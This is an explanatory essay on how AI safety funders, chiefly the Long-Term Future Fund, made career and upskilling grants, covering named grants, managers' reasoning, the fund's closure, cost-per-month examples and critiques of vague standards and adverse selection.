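# Funding AI safety grantees for career capital rather than project output

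## What career grants are and who has made them

A career grant is made more for its effect on the recipient's later career than for the work it funds. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, such a grant usually covers one person's living costs while they study for some months, do a first research project or are between jobs. Several charitable funders make these grants, and the clearest public record of their reasoning comes from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which operated from 2017 to 2026. The LTFF grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

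In its April 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave Orpheus Lummis $10,000 to study before pursuing a PhD in machine learning. According to application excerpts in the fund's payout report, *April 2019* (2019), Lummis planned to work through standard textbooks, write well-known reinforcement learning algorithms from scratch, read the literature on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and join a reading group at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The plan also included two projects that other people could have used, a public index of AI safety papers and a tool for setting priorities on English Wikipedia.

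Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, argued that time for self-study and reflection can be "exceptionally important" for people starting out in alignment. He thought this was especially true of people on a conventional academic path, because that path could push them straight into research that makes AI more capable. He believed, with some uncertainty, that such research does harm on balance even when the researcher cares about safety. He also wanted the Montreal alignment community to have someone with the time and skill to organise events and enough technical knowledge to follow the research.

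Habryka said this grant was "probably the one I feel least confident about" of those he recommended that round. The LTFF had already paid Lummis to run an AI safety event, which had gone well, but Habryka did not know Lummis well and had not yet looked into the positive reviews he had received. He was comfortable with less checking because the grant was the smallest of the 21 in the round and seemed unlikely to do much damage. His argument depended on whether some months of reading would change what Lummis went on to do, which is much harder to check than whether the index of papers existed.

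### What the money buys

Career grants build what is usually called career capital. 80,000 Hours' *Career capital*, a topic page from a charity that gives career advice, defines it as the skills, connections, credentials and financial resources that can help a person have a bigger impact in the future. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) adds character and lists savings as runway, meaning the time a person can go without other income. Reputation is also career capital. Project output is what the funded work produces, such as a paper, a tool or an event.

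To judge either kind of benefit, a funder has to compare it with what would have happened without the grant. In the LTFF's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), Thomas Larsen described that alternative for a $50,000 grant to Joseph Bloom to study the inner workings of a type of AI model. Larsen expected that without the money, Bloom would look for funding elsewhere and, failing that, for an engineering job at a safety organisation. Larsen thought such jobs were generally more productive than independent research but hard to get, so he encouraged Bloom to apply for them but still recommended the grant.

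Many career grants, including the Lummis grant, are upskilling grants, which pay for study. The table of grants published by Bergal and colleagues lists dozens of these, including $1,400 to extend an online course in deep reinforcement learning, $2,000 for a certificate in testing computer systems for security holes, $14,488 for six months of AI safety study before the recipient joined the British civil service, and $110,000 for a year of study to prepare for "an impactful job in the field". The larger grants mostly cover living costs. The LTFF often offered new and unproven recipients about 70% of what it expected them to earn for similar work in industry. Caleb Parikh, who ran the LTFF's parent organisation, EA Funds, said the aim was to let people move into the field without a huge sacrifice while still discouraging "grifters".

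Other grants pay for a first research project, which the recipient does partly to find out whether research suits them. One person received $62,040 for nine months of part-time work to "test fit for theoretical research". Another received $20,000 for four months of a year set aside for research and testing fit, and a third got $9,000 to try out social science on AI governance (the laws and institutions that might control AI) before proposing a master's degree.

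Of the types of career grant, support between jobs is the least tied to project output. In March 2023 the LTFF awarded an anonymous applicant $12,000 for two months of living expenses "while waiting to join a US think tank". Habryka had argued for this kind of support in 2019, when he recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left the research group AI Impacts. He wrote that years of scarce funding had kept salaries in the field low, so researchers whose jobs did not work out often had little savings to live on and soon entered "an emergency mode" in which short-term income crowded out learning and research. McCaslin also planned to research AI forecasting during the grant, so it partly funded a project.

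Grants commonly pay for both research and training. One grant of $43,600 covered seven months of research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and training in machine learning engineering, but its description doesn't show how the money was divided. A grant whose description names a concrete product may still have been made for career reasons. In February 2022 the LTFF gave $200,000 to three people to build Manifold Markets, a website where users bet play money on future events. Linchuan Zhang, the fund manager who evaluated the application, wrote at the time that he saw it as an investment in three strong engineers who wanted to do this sort of work, and in their team. Those two reasons were enough for him without any view on whether play-money prediction markets were a good idea. A count of career grants based only on the one-line descriptions would therefore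 miss some and wrongly include others.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

Asya Bergal, who joined the LTFF in 2020 and chaired it from 2021, describes it in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) as one of the first grantmakers to give small grants to individuals. Its managers generally worked three to ten hours a week on applications alongside other jobs, often in the field they were funding. EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee.

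The fund was still small in 2020, when it received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. The numbers rose steeply after Bergal replaced its three rounds a year with applications at any time. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* reports that it received 878 applications from March 2022 to March 2023 and funded 263 of them, for about $9.1 million, or $34,600 on average. In 2026, EA Funds put the fund's lifetime total at more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million.

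The LTFF is unusually useful for understanding career grants because its managers signed their reasoning. In 2019, the manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote it up. Habryka added that he could have justified some grants with arguments that were easier to defend in public, but that he had tried to give the ones that actually persuaded him, even where they were hard to follow.

The fund's fullest explanations of upskilling grants come from a period when it made few of them. Bergal later stopped requiring detailed reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. She also let recipients opt out of public reporting, and 11% of the funding recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 was ultimately not publicly reported. The payout report for those months has long write-ups for about fifteen grants, none of them purely for study, and most of the rest get a line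 in a table. Upskilling grants became common during this period. In the comments under the report, a representative of the fund first said it had been making them for only one or two years, then, when a reader pointed to early 2019, corrected this to say that it had made "a large quantity" only for a few years.

However, the fund did officially state the purpose of these grants during the busier period. At their lawyers' request, Bergal and colleagues included a "special note on upskilling grants". In it, they state that one of the fund's charitable purposes is to encourage "qualified and thoughtful individuals" to think about global catastrophic risks and find solutions to them. The fund pays such people to research subjects like AI alignment so that they learn more about them, or perhaps change careers to work on them fully.

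Under the eligibility criteria in the same report, every applicant had to show some evidence of the skills needed for the planned work or study. A grant would also generally either support a project likely to improve humanity's long-term prospects or provide "career support", such as conference travel, online courses or time for skill development. The report's rationale for career support was that it can increase a person's positive impact over a whole career. Applicants for this support did not need a promising project, but they had to show a strong interest in a priority area such as AI risk. An application that showed familiarity with the field could be enough evidence of that interest.

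This wording may not fully reflect what the managers thought. When a reader objected that the criterion on career stage seemed to include everyone, a member of the fund replied that parts of the appendix were a compromise between the LTFF and other people at its parent charity. But the grants match the wording. In March 2022 the LTFF awarded an anonymous applicant $12,600 for a three-month internship "to develop career capital in policy advocacy", and the grant description doesn't mention any output.

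### Other funders with the same purpose

Coefficient Giving, the large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, runs a programme called *Career development and transition funding*. It pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study, professional certificates, periods of career exploration and other activities "relevant to building career capital". People at any career stage and in any country can apply. They have to explain how the activity would help them into a career that could reduce catastrophic risks, and the foundation accepts that their plans may be unlikely to work out. It wants to pay only where its money makes a difference, so it may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support from elsewhere. The foundation was not wholly separate from the LTFF, since Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the smaller fund's money in 2022.

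In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began evaluating these applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety. Coefficient expected the arrangement to last several weeks and kept the final decisions. BlueDot also makes its own *Career Transition Grants*, on rather different terms. They run from $20,000 to $200,000 and require full-time commitment. By November 2026 BlueDot had awarded 84 of them, worth $5.3 million in total. The average grant was about $63,000, well above the LTFF's average in 2022–23.

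Coefficient Giving will pay for a master's, a PhD or law school, but BlueDot generally will not, because it thinks a degree is not the most direct route to useful work for most people. BlueDot also asks for weekly updates and looks for plans that would produce something valuable even if the intended career never happens, so it gives some weight to project output even in its career grants. It has a separate scheme for smaller amounts, which BlueDot's *Grants* describes as fast funding "to run a project, host an event or test an idea". It had made 1,359 of those grants, worth $4.3 million in total.

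### The closure of the LTFF

The growth of such programmes was part of the reason the LTFF shut. Its managers announced the decision on 11 August 2026, and the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* page gives the same date for the launch of the fund's successor. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh, by then the LTFF's lead, recalled that few others made AI safety grants in 2017. Since then, he wrote, other grantmakers had set up programmes that handled large numbers of applications and funded career transition grants, among other things.

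Parikh's other reasons had more to do with the work of grantmaking. He thought the field lacked the ability to notice important considerations that others had missed and then act on them, and he doubted that a shortage of hours for evaluating applications was the main obstacle to spending large sums well. He saw full-time grantmaking as a poor way to develop that ability because it leaves little time for building organisations or doing technical work. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. There was also friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Some of the grants Parikh was most excited about carried legal or reputational risks for the charity, and he gave grants to individuals as an example of legally complex ones. Over time he began shaping which grants he considered around what the charity could easily handle. He did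 not give disappointing results from career grants as a reason.

The managers also chose not to pass on the name. Parikh thought the LTFF's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own.

About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside three-quarters of it, about $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other projects within the LTFF's scope, and kept the final say over where it went. Most of this was to go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had just started, on which evaluators rank projects and donors choose whose rankings to follow. Lightcone Commons planned to distribute about $20 million in that round and had decided the grants by November 2026. The remaining quarter, about $0.9 million, went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which gives priority to new organisations. Individuals can still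 apply to this fund, and its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

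## How a grant can pay off through a later career

A career grant succeeds if the recipient goes on to do valuable work that they would otherwise have done later, less well or not at all. The LTFF's managers described four main ways this can happen. The money can give someone time to look for the right job, pay for training or a credential, let them find out whether research suits them, or free up working hours for someone already in the field.

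### Runway

Oliver Habryka argued for giving Tegan McCaslin $30,000 in 2019 partly because he worried that researchers between jobs would put short-term income ahead of learning. Drawing on advice from Y Combinator, a start-up investor, he also argued that it is easier to move someone who has already shown skill and earned trust than to find someone new, because an equally able outsider would need a few years to get to know the community.

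Habryka recommended the grant to give McCaslin time to try out at several organisations and find a role. He had read a little of her research and thought it promising, but he wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's payout report that this "was not the reason why I recommended this grant". If she came back in six months for money to focus on solo research, he would want to spend much longer reading her work.

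McCaslin was still working independently in 2021, when the LTFF gave her a third grant, of $80,401. This time, Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the fund, supported the grant mainly because of what she had produced with the first two, a report comparing the brains of primates and birds and a draft comparing biological evolution with deep learning. He had some doubts about whether independent research was the best setting for her. He warned that people who do it for years can drift away from what the field needs, and that they often get little feedback and few readers. Eth saw no sign of such drift in McCaslin's work, but his concerns describe fairly well how a grant meant to support someone until they find a job can fail, if the search drags on and they fill the time with solo research.

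A grant can also support someone who has no clear next step. In 2021 JJ Hepburn, who advised people trying to enter AI safety, received $25,000 for six months because his organisation's future was uncertain. Evan Hubinger wrote in Bergal, Habryka and colleagues' *July 2021* (2021) that he had no firm view on what Hepburn should do next, but wanted him to have time to work it out without taking a day job.

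### Training and credentials

In 2021 the LTFF gave Amon Elders $250,000, its largest grant of that round, for a PhD in computer science with a focus on AI safety. Adam Gleave, who wrote up the grant, thought PhDs generally teach research skills well and provide a valuable credential, and that some students also do useful research along the way. He was often reluctant to fund PhDs, because good applicants can usually get money elsewhere and the LTFF may see mostly those other funders have turned down. But Elders was ineligible for most British funding after Brexit, and waiting for the sources still open to him would have delayed him by a year.

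Gleave's main concern was that Elders might end up working on topics with no bearing on the long-term future. That would not matter much if Elders moved to safety after the PhD, but Gleave thought research directions were often "sticky", partly because teams tend to hire people who have already done similar work. He also thought it reasonable for a student to begin by imitating the research of people nearby, who can give the most detailed feedback. This imitation is good training, but it can also make it harder to change subjects after the PhD.

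Some credentials matter because a particular employer requires them. Aryeh Englander received $100,000 to go half-time at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, a research centre with close ties to the US government, while he took a PhD. The laboratory would not let him lead an AI safety project without a PhD. Hubinger called the grant "quite marginal". It would take Englander away from work that might be useful in itself, and his university was little known outside the laboratory. The grant made sense only if he stayed at the laboratory, as he said he planned to.

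Other grants funded degrees as a way into the field. Andrei Alexandru, a software engineer, received $27,645 for a master's in machine learning at Cambridge, and Hubinger said he generally favoured applications of this kind from people who cared about safety. Kai Sandbrink received $4,950 towards a PhD at Oxford. Gleave expected most of the benefit to come from Sandbrink's later career and called the case for the research itself "tenuous".

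### A test of fit

Funders can use trial grants to learn who does well at research. One guest manager at the LTFF said the fund was often keen to pay people to try alignment research for about six months, and could then keep supporting those who did well. Grants were usually set at 70% of industry pay, but the managers adjusted that share for each person. Someone who could earn $300,000 would probably get a smaller share, and someone who could earn $50,000 might get the full amount or more.

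A trial can be worth funding even if the person doesn't continue. In 2019 Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg received $20,000 for three months to start a novel about existential risk and see whether full-time writing suited her. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), Habryka wrote that he liked the short period because she could change course if the project went badly. Internships can also let people test a career. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, did three safety internships in a year. He described them to Asya Bergal, who now makes grants at Coefficient Giving, for her essay *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). He called the theoretical work in one of them "kind of useless" for its impact, but another convinced him that safety research was a real career.

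A trial can give the wrong answer. MATS, which runs a research training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and reported that three-month fellowships are often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. A solo grant has roughly the opposite problem. Gleave thought it hard to be productive in isolation, so a person who would do well on a team might spend six months alone and conclude that they are no good at research.

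### More working time

Sören Mindermann already had a place on a machine learning PhD at Oxford when the LTFF gave him $36,982 in 2019. He hoped to roughly double his stipend of £15,000 a year. He said he was compromising on taxis, food, housing and health care, and losing time comparing prices. The fund gave him another $41,869 in 2021, which he expected to spend on things like office equipment, meal replacements and a cleaner.

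Gleave estimated that $20,000 a year would buy a student like Mindermann 2 to 8 extra hours of productive work a week, or about 100 to 400 hours a year. That is roughly $50 to $200 an hour. He would be very excited to buy an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time for $50, would weakly favour it at $100 and would lean against it at $200, though these limits could be four times higher or lower for a particular person. He gave no measurements that would narrow his estimate.

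He was willing to pay a little more for hours from people already in the field. He would rather have ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of work than eleven who each produce one, because a larger field spends more time communicating and a field's reputation depends partly on its average researcher.

Extra hours produce more research immediately, but Gleave also expected them to help later, since a student's record during a PhD strongly affects which jobs they can get. The work might again be on the wrong subject. Mindermann had published on causal inference and had a paper in *Science* on government measures against COVID-19, which impressed Gleave, but none of this work had focused directly on improving the long-term future. Gleave saw about a 25% chance that Mindermann would not change direction within three years, in which case Gleave said he would regret the grant.

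### Acceleration and trajectory change

A grant can speed up someone's entry into AI safety (acceleration) or bring in someone who would otherwise have stayed out (trajectory change). Joar Skalse's 2019 application for $10,000 was a clear case of acceleration. He already intended to do safety research after his degree and wanted to learn enough machine learning to do it "sooner than otherwise". Julian Hazell, who worked on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, similarly told Bergal that he would probably have found his way into the field eventually, but that a career grant from the foundation and a fellowship made him useful much faster.

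All else being equal, Gleave preferred paying for someone to start a PhD over topping up the income of an existing student, who would probably stay in the field anyway. But he thought the LTFF could rarely change a career this way, because most talented researchers find other funding, such as a supervisor's grants. He expected that the fund's grants to PhD students had most often "merely accelerated their entry into a PhD program".

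If Elders would certainly have found another funder after a year, the $250,000 grant bought twelve months of research at about $20,800 each, though the other funder would then have kept its money. If he would never have found one, the grant may have bought a whole research career.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose a $40,000 grant raises someone's chance of a five-year career in AI safety from 40% to 50%. Suppose also that it brings them in six months sooner if they would have entered anyway. The expected gain is then:

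0.10 × 60 + 0.40 × 6 = 8.4 researcher-months

Of 100 such recipients, ten enter the field who would otherwise have stayed out, and each works in it for 60 months. Another forty would have entered anyway, and each gains six months of work. The grants cost about $4,760 per month gained. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Chance without the grant | Length of career that counts | Months from trajectory change | Months from acceleration | Total months | Cost per month |
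|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 years | 6.0 | 2.4 | 8.4 | $4,760 |
| 48% | 5 years | 1.2 | 2.88 | 4.08 | $9,800 |
| 40% | 2 years | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | $8,330 |

I doubt any funder could reliably tell an applicant with a 40% chance from one with a 48% chance, but that difference doubles the cost.

The example leaves out the recipient's later salary, which somebody has to pay. At $120,000 a year, that is $10,000 a month, about twice what the grant costs per month in the first row. The example also counts every month the same, however good the work is, so a PhD that made someone a much better researcher without changing when or whether they entered the field would appear worthless. It also ignores project output, which was most of the case for McCaslin's second renewal, for example.

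### Whether training still has time to pay back

The last row of the table matters because many people expect AI systems to take over much of AI research soon. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, its co-founder Benjamin Todd cited a forecast by Jack Clark of Anthropic that gave this a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028. A commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will "forever lag behind" the best AI systems at research, and would already put less effort into attracting beginners.

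Junior technical work looks the most exposed to automation. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, March 2026) predicted that AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within six to twelve months. That includes implementing a method from a paper, which is close to what Orpheus Lummis planned to practise in 2019. Africa expected people to remain essential for at least 18 months in turning vague worries into precise questions and in choosing what to research, and wanted funders to back people who are good at this and stop paying for "implementation capacity". Anthropic has reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers found a way to reduce a model's deception that worked better than ideas from experienced researchers. But the agents' methods could be scored on benchmarks, and Africa argues that AI automates research fastest where results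 are easy to check.

The employers who spoke to MATS also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. But they found that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools, because the seniors noticed badly designed code that juniors often accepted. If they are right, automation makes judgement more valuable, which supports some kinds of training, provided there is enough time for people to develop that judgement.

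People disagree most about PhDs. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* points out that they take three to seven years and recommends direct work to anyone who mainly wants skills or credibility. *more people getting into ai safety should do a phd* replies that the alternatives are usually much worse at training people to lead research, though it accepts that most roles don't need a PhD. In the example, suppose that training delays by six months the people who would otherwise have gone straight into a safety job. If five years of useful work remain after the training, the grant still gains 3.6 researcher-months, at about $11,100 each. If only two years remain, the $40,000 buys no additional research time, because the 2.4 months gained from new entrants equal the 2.4 months lost to delay.

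Todd argues for patience because some people become far more useful with time. He guessed that someone with ten years' experience and an influential government job might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. A student might therefore do better to prepare for a scenario in which AI automates AI research in the early 2030s, even at the risk of being too late. People who are already established have less to gain from waiting and can concentrate on the next few years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, separates how likely each timeline is from how much good a person could do if it came about. It disputes the assumption that people can clearly do more good if timelines are short.

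Another participant in the discussion of Bergal's essay had often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. This suggests that a six-month trial or a short course could lead to useful work in time even in the two-year case. By contrast, a grant like the one to Elders now depends much more on what happens in the 2030s than it did in 2021.

### People or organisations

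The Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor, objects to paying for more training for a different reason. EA Funds argued in the launch announcement that the field had plenty of fellowships, courses and upskilling grants, but much less support for starting new organisations. It cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending. Organisations turn such money into jobs and projects, and they take time to build.

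There is good evidence that the field struggles to absorb newcomers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. MATS found that organisations turned away promising juniors because they lacked senior people to supervise them, even when they had money to hire. A grant that helps one junior researcher get a job may therefore keep another out. If an equally good candidate would otherwise have done half of the 8.4 months in the example, the real gain is 4.2 months and the cost rises to about $9,520 per month.

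New organisations would not fix this by themselves, since they need experienced people too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes employers who receive hundreds of applications for generalist jobs and find almost nobody suitable. Senior operations staff are especially scarce, and those in business find it very hard to move into the field. This seems more a reason to give career grants to different people, such as experienced managers, than to stop giving them. The Transformative AI Fund's argument depends most on a shortage of founders, for which the review found only anecdotal evidence.

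Founders also need money to live on while they get started. EA Funds argues that most people who want to start something must weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job, and that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Bergal that his earlier personal grants had eased his worries about money and a stable career. He also said that Apollo would not exist without MATS, where he developed its research agenda and found its first staff, and that philanthropic funders then provided its starting capital.

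## How fund managers judged applicants, and whether the standard is too vague

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) scored all applications on the same scale, whether the applicant wanted to write a paper or study for six months. According to the fund's August 2023 description, one manager, called the principal investigator, looked into an application's benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average was above its funding bar. The bar was 2.0 until November 2022. The managers then raised it to 2.5, and to 2.9 in the summer of 2023, because donations were unusually low and applications had become better and more numerous.

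Few people looked at each application. Linchuan Zhang (Linch), Caleb Parikh (calebp) and most of the other managers answered questions about the process a few weeks later in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023). They said two or three managers usually rated an application, and more did if it was close to the bar or a mistake would have serious consequences. Habryka described a less thorough process, in which one manager evaluated the vast majority of grants alone because there were so many requests, and the chair then did a sanity check.

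A score of zero was supposed to mean that a grant would do no more good than burning the money. But one manager gave grants that looked slightly harmful a low positive score so that more confident colleagues could outvote that manager, while another gave them a negative score and offered to change it. The managers scored precisely only near the bar because they mainly wanted to know whether an application would clear it.

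Fund managers rarely calculated what a grant would achieve per dollar. In the comments under the payout report by Bergal and colleagues, a representative of the fund guessed that managers did explicit cost-effectiveness calculations for 5–20% of grants. Another manager had done them for whole classes of grant, such as independent research, and used rough rules for individual cases. A third compared each application with a grant that was only just worth making. If that grant cost $20,000 and the new applicant wanted $60,000, the manager asked whether three grants like the $20,000 one would do more good.

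For career grants, this often meant comparing people. Gabriel Mukobi asked for help with tuition for a master's in computer science at Stanford, and the managers compared him with MATS graduates who only just met their bar for funding. They thought he was better than the median MATS graduate at finding his own direction and motivating himself. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues wrote in the payout report for May 2023 to March 2024 that some managers were sceptical of his proposed research, but that the fund did not consider this critical for a grant meant to build his skills and career. He received $40,680.

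### What counted as promise

Zhang described the typical borderline applicant in the August 2023 post from the Long-Term Future Fund. This was someone finishing or just out of a degree at an Ivy League university or similar, who wanted to try independent research, take a course, or read enough to work out which catastrophic risks matter most. They had perhaps joined a reading group and seemed more able than average, but not exceptional. Zhang would think better of such a person if he saw:

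- further signs of dedication
- a more substantial track record in a relevant area
- indications of exceptional talent
- other signs that an early investment in their career could be notably successful.

The last of these nearly restates what the others are supposed to predict. His warning signs were more concrete and included deceitfulness, a tendency to take risky action without consulting others, and rumours of bad conduct too minor for a formal investigation. For junior people in AI governance, he also looked for experience of fairly independent research and access to good mentors, which he thought made them less likely to lose direction or become depressed.

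Zhang thought the median application of this kind, with nothing special in its favour, would score just above 2.0 and a little below 2.5. An equally promising beginner could therefore have got a grant in mid-2022 but been rejected in 2023. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the bar they adopted at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year.

In the question session with Linch and colleagues, Daniel Eth said that the main expected benefit of funding such people was often not their initial work but "the chance that the researcher winds up being surprisingly good". On this view, the fund can do well even if most of these grants disappoint. The managers also tended to fund an application when one of them was very excited and the rest were neutral. Averaging the scores allows this, since a 5 and two 2s average 3.0, which clears even the highest bar,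 while three scores of 2.5 do not.

### Pay as a filter

The rule of paying about 70% of an industry salary also affected who applied. Managers changed the requested amount only if it was far from that level, and they cut high requests more readily than they raised low ones. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka wrote that the rule was partly meant to put off people who expected little supervision and thought they could get away "without a ton of legible progress". Low pay was thus partly a substitute for requiring results, but a crude one, because it also puts off sincere applicants with children or debts.

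Habryka thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. Without that addition, a stipend set at 70% of an equivalent salary is worth only about 50–58% of it. Zhang said the usual rule would give grantees doing PhDs far more than their fellow students, but normal academic stipends would leave them worse off than other recipients whose work might matter less. The managers disagreed about which comparison was fair.

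### Alexander Turner and Manifold

Habryka first recommended funding Alexander Turner in 2019, when Turner was a third-year PhD student working on ways to make an AI system pursue a goal without changing much else in the world. In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report, Habryka wrote that this work was very unlikely to lead to much progress on what he saw as the core problems. He would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large, if researchers he trusted had not been excited about the work. But he endorsed the way Turner went about the research.

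The fund supported Turner again in 2020, 2021 and 2022. In spring 2023 it approved $115,411 for a team he led and $220,000 for another year of his own research. Turner had moved on to proving when AI systems would seek power, and then to shard theory, which concerns how the rewards used in training shape a system's values. Habryka was not excited about either direction, but he thought these grants were probably among the best the LTFF had made in recent years. Turner had done high-quality work and found more than Habryka expected. Habryka argued that funders should especially reward someone whose results show that the funders were partly wrong about a line of research.

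By 2023, Habryka had several years of Turner's work to judge and needed to rely much less on other people's opinions. But he said he had no space to explain in detail how the research had changed his views. Although readers could see that Turner had impressed a sceptic, they couldn't tell what would have led Habryka to stop funding him.

Zhang's $200,000 grant to the founders of Manifold Markets was based more on the applicants themselves. It was his first substantial investigation for the fund. He believed the three engineers were roughly good enough to work at Google and would otherwise be earning money to donate or doing something less useful. Early users praised them, and they were adding features much faster than other forecasting projects.

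He was at first very happy with the result. In June 2023 he wrote that he had "grown more confused" about the grant's value, although the team was performing as well as he had expected or somewhat better. High start-up valuations had ended along with near-zero interest rates, and effective altruism had lost much of its funding, so $200,000 now seemed like a lot more to give up. He had also seen much more evidence of the founders' skill than of whether prediction markets were the best use of it. He was still broadly glad that Manifold existed.

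### The vagueness objection

In the published notes on Manifold, Zhang did not name a result that would have made the grant a failure. Many career grants have the same gap, which is the most basic reason to call the standard vague. If the aim is for someone to develop, the funder can count a paper, a job or a place on a PhD as success, or even a decision to leave research, because the grant has then tested the person's fit. A reader of the August 2023 post asked how the managers evaluated "the success of grants for upskilling or exploration". When the Long-Term Future Fund advertised for a full-time chair, it listed the value of independent research and upskilling, compared with funding established organisations, among the questions still to settle.

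One reply is that a beginner's project is also hard to judge. When four people from the MATS programme asked for $167,480 to continue their work on detecting dishonesty in AI systems, Thomas Larsen considered whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely the team was to succeed. He thought it might slightly improve monitoring but was not very useful towards a full solution. Strong references from two researchers made him much more excited, and he wanted to give the team a chance and see how they did. So even for a project grant, his decision rested partly on the people. Still, Larsen could later check whether the team had extended the paper they were building on, while a manager who pays for six months of reading has no equivalent result to check.

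Even when a funder looks for results, it can define them very broadly. A reader commenting on the report by Bergal and colleagues asked what share of upskilling recipients were doing impactful work in the relevant subject several years later. The fund's representative had little data that far out, but said lightweight internal checks suggested the grants often helped people do impactful work "in or outside of the specific area" they had studied. There is a good case for counting both, since someone who studies machine learning and then becomes a useful civil servant has not wasted the grant. But almost any career can contain work that somebody considers impactful, and the people who made the grants also decided what counted. The fund hoped to involve outside groups in a fuller review.

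Results also come late, perhaps after the manager who made the decision has left and the fund has made hundreds of similar grants. Another reader in the same discussion disagreed that this was a special problem, and thought upskilling grants were among the easiest AI grants to assess over two to five years. It is easier to find out whether someone works in AI safety than whether a theoretical idea will eventually matter. Some signs also come sooner. Mukobi reported new publications and offers from four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, but he already had a perfect grade average and had started Stanford's AI alignment group, so he might have got those offers anyway.

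The complaint that judging promise favours people the managers already know goes back to the comments on the April 2019 grants. Habryka said he had rejected some good plans because he did not have time to assess the applicants, and that this probably explained a skew towards people the team had dealt with before. A commenter replied that they would much prefer a fund where living near a grantmaker, or otherwise knowing one, was not a key part of getting a grant. Habryka answered that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 recipients he had written up. He said that referrals from people he trusted did matter, as did good judgement in public discussions online. In the same round, another manager recommended a grant to someone he had founded a software company with, and disclosed the connection.

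The applicants came largely from the effective altruism community. In 2023, Parikh looked at about 200 recent applications and estimated that 50–60% of the applicants had heard of the fund through the community's forum, groups, events or personal connections. The estimate doesn't show who won grants. But people who already attend the community's events can more easily show the kind of dedication Zhang looked for, and a capable outsider may have nobody to write a reference that the managers will trust.

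Funders can lose less money on these mistakes by starting with small grants. In July 2022 the LTFF gave Amrita Nair $1,000 for three months of study to test her fit for technical AI safety. In February 2023 it gave her $5,000 to spend three more months on an experiment that Evan Hubinger had proposed. Other study grants were much larger, such as $96,000 for Chu Chen to spend a year learning technical alignment research.

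Managers can then judge a second application partly on what came of the first grant. In a question session in December 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund said that all recipients had to submit progress reports and that it would evaluate in detail the past work of anyone who applied for a renewal. It also said that many grants were too small to justify evaluating every one. Small first grants therefore limit the losses, but they may also mean that nobody looks closely at a recipient who spends the money and never applies again.

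There is some evidence that funders judged renewal applications on earlier results. Linch Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (August 2023) describes anonymised applications that he had seen funders reject. One came from a person whose earlier research grant had produced no results, not even negative ones, and no explanation. Another came from someone whose earlier results were mediocre, which Zhang thought was perhaps the most common reason for rejection on his list.

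But disappointing results did not always rule a person out. Zhang and Parikh made up grants by modifying and blending real applications, to show donors what their money might fund. One was $85,000 for a computer science PhD graduate to spend a year on agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to pursue goals. This person had already received money to study machine learning safety, "without substantial results". The Long-Term Future Fund would fund this application at a bar of 2.0 but not at 2.5. Under the standard it used until November 2022, an applicant like this could therefore receive a large second grant after an unproductive first one. The example leaves out most of what managers would know about a real person, and perhaps the new subject suited this one better. Even so, the example is hard to reconcile with the claim that renewals correct the mistakes of first grants.

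### Applicants whom other funders rejected

Adam Gleave worried that the LTFF might mostly see PhD applicants whom other funders had turned down, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose 100 people apply to one funder and half of them would use the money well. The funder picks 35 of the good half and 10 of the others, so 78% of its grants go to good applicants. The 55 people it rejects, of whom only 15 would use the money well, then apply to a second funder that is equally good at judging applicants. The second funder picks about 10 or 11 of those 15 and 8 of the other 40, so only about 57% of its grants go to good applicants.

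Zhang wrote about this to warn new funders, who could not easily tell why an applicant still needed money. Some donors had told one of his colleagues that they funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them, but in several cases the LTFF had already rejected the project.

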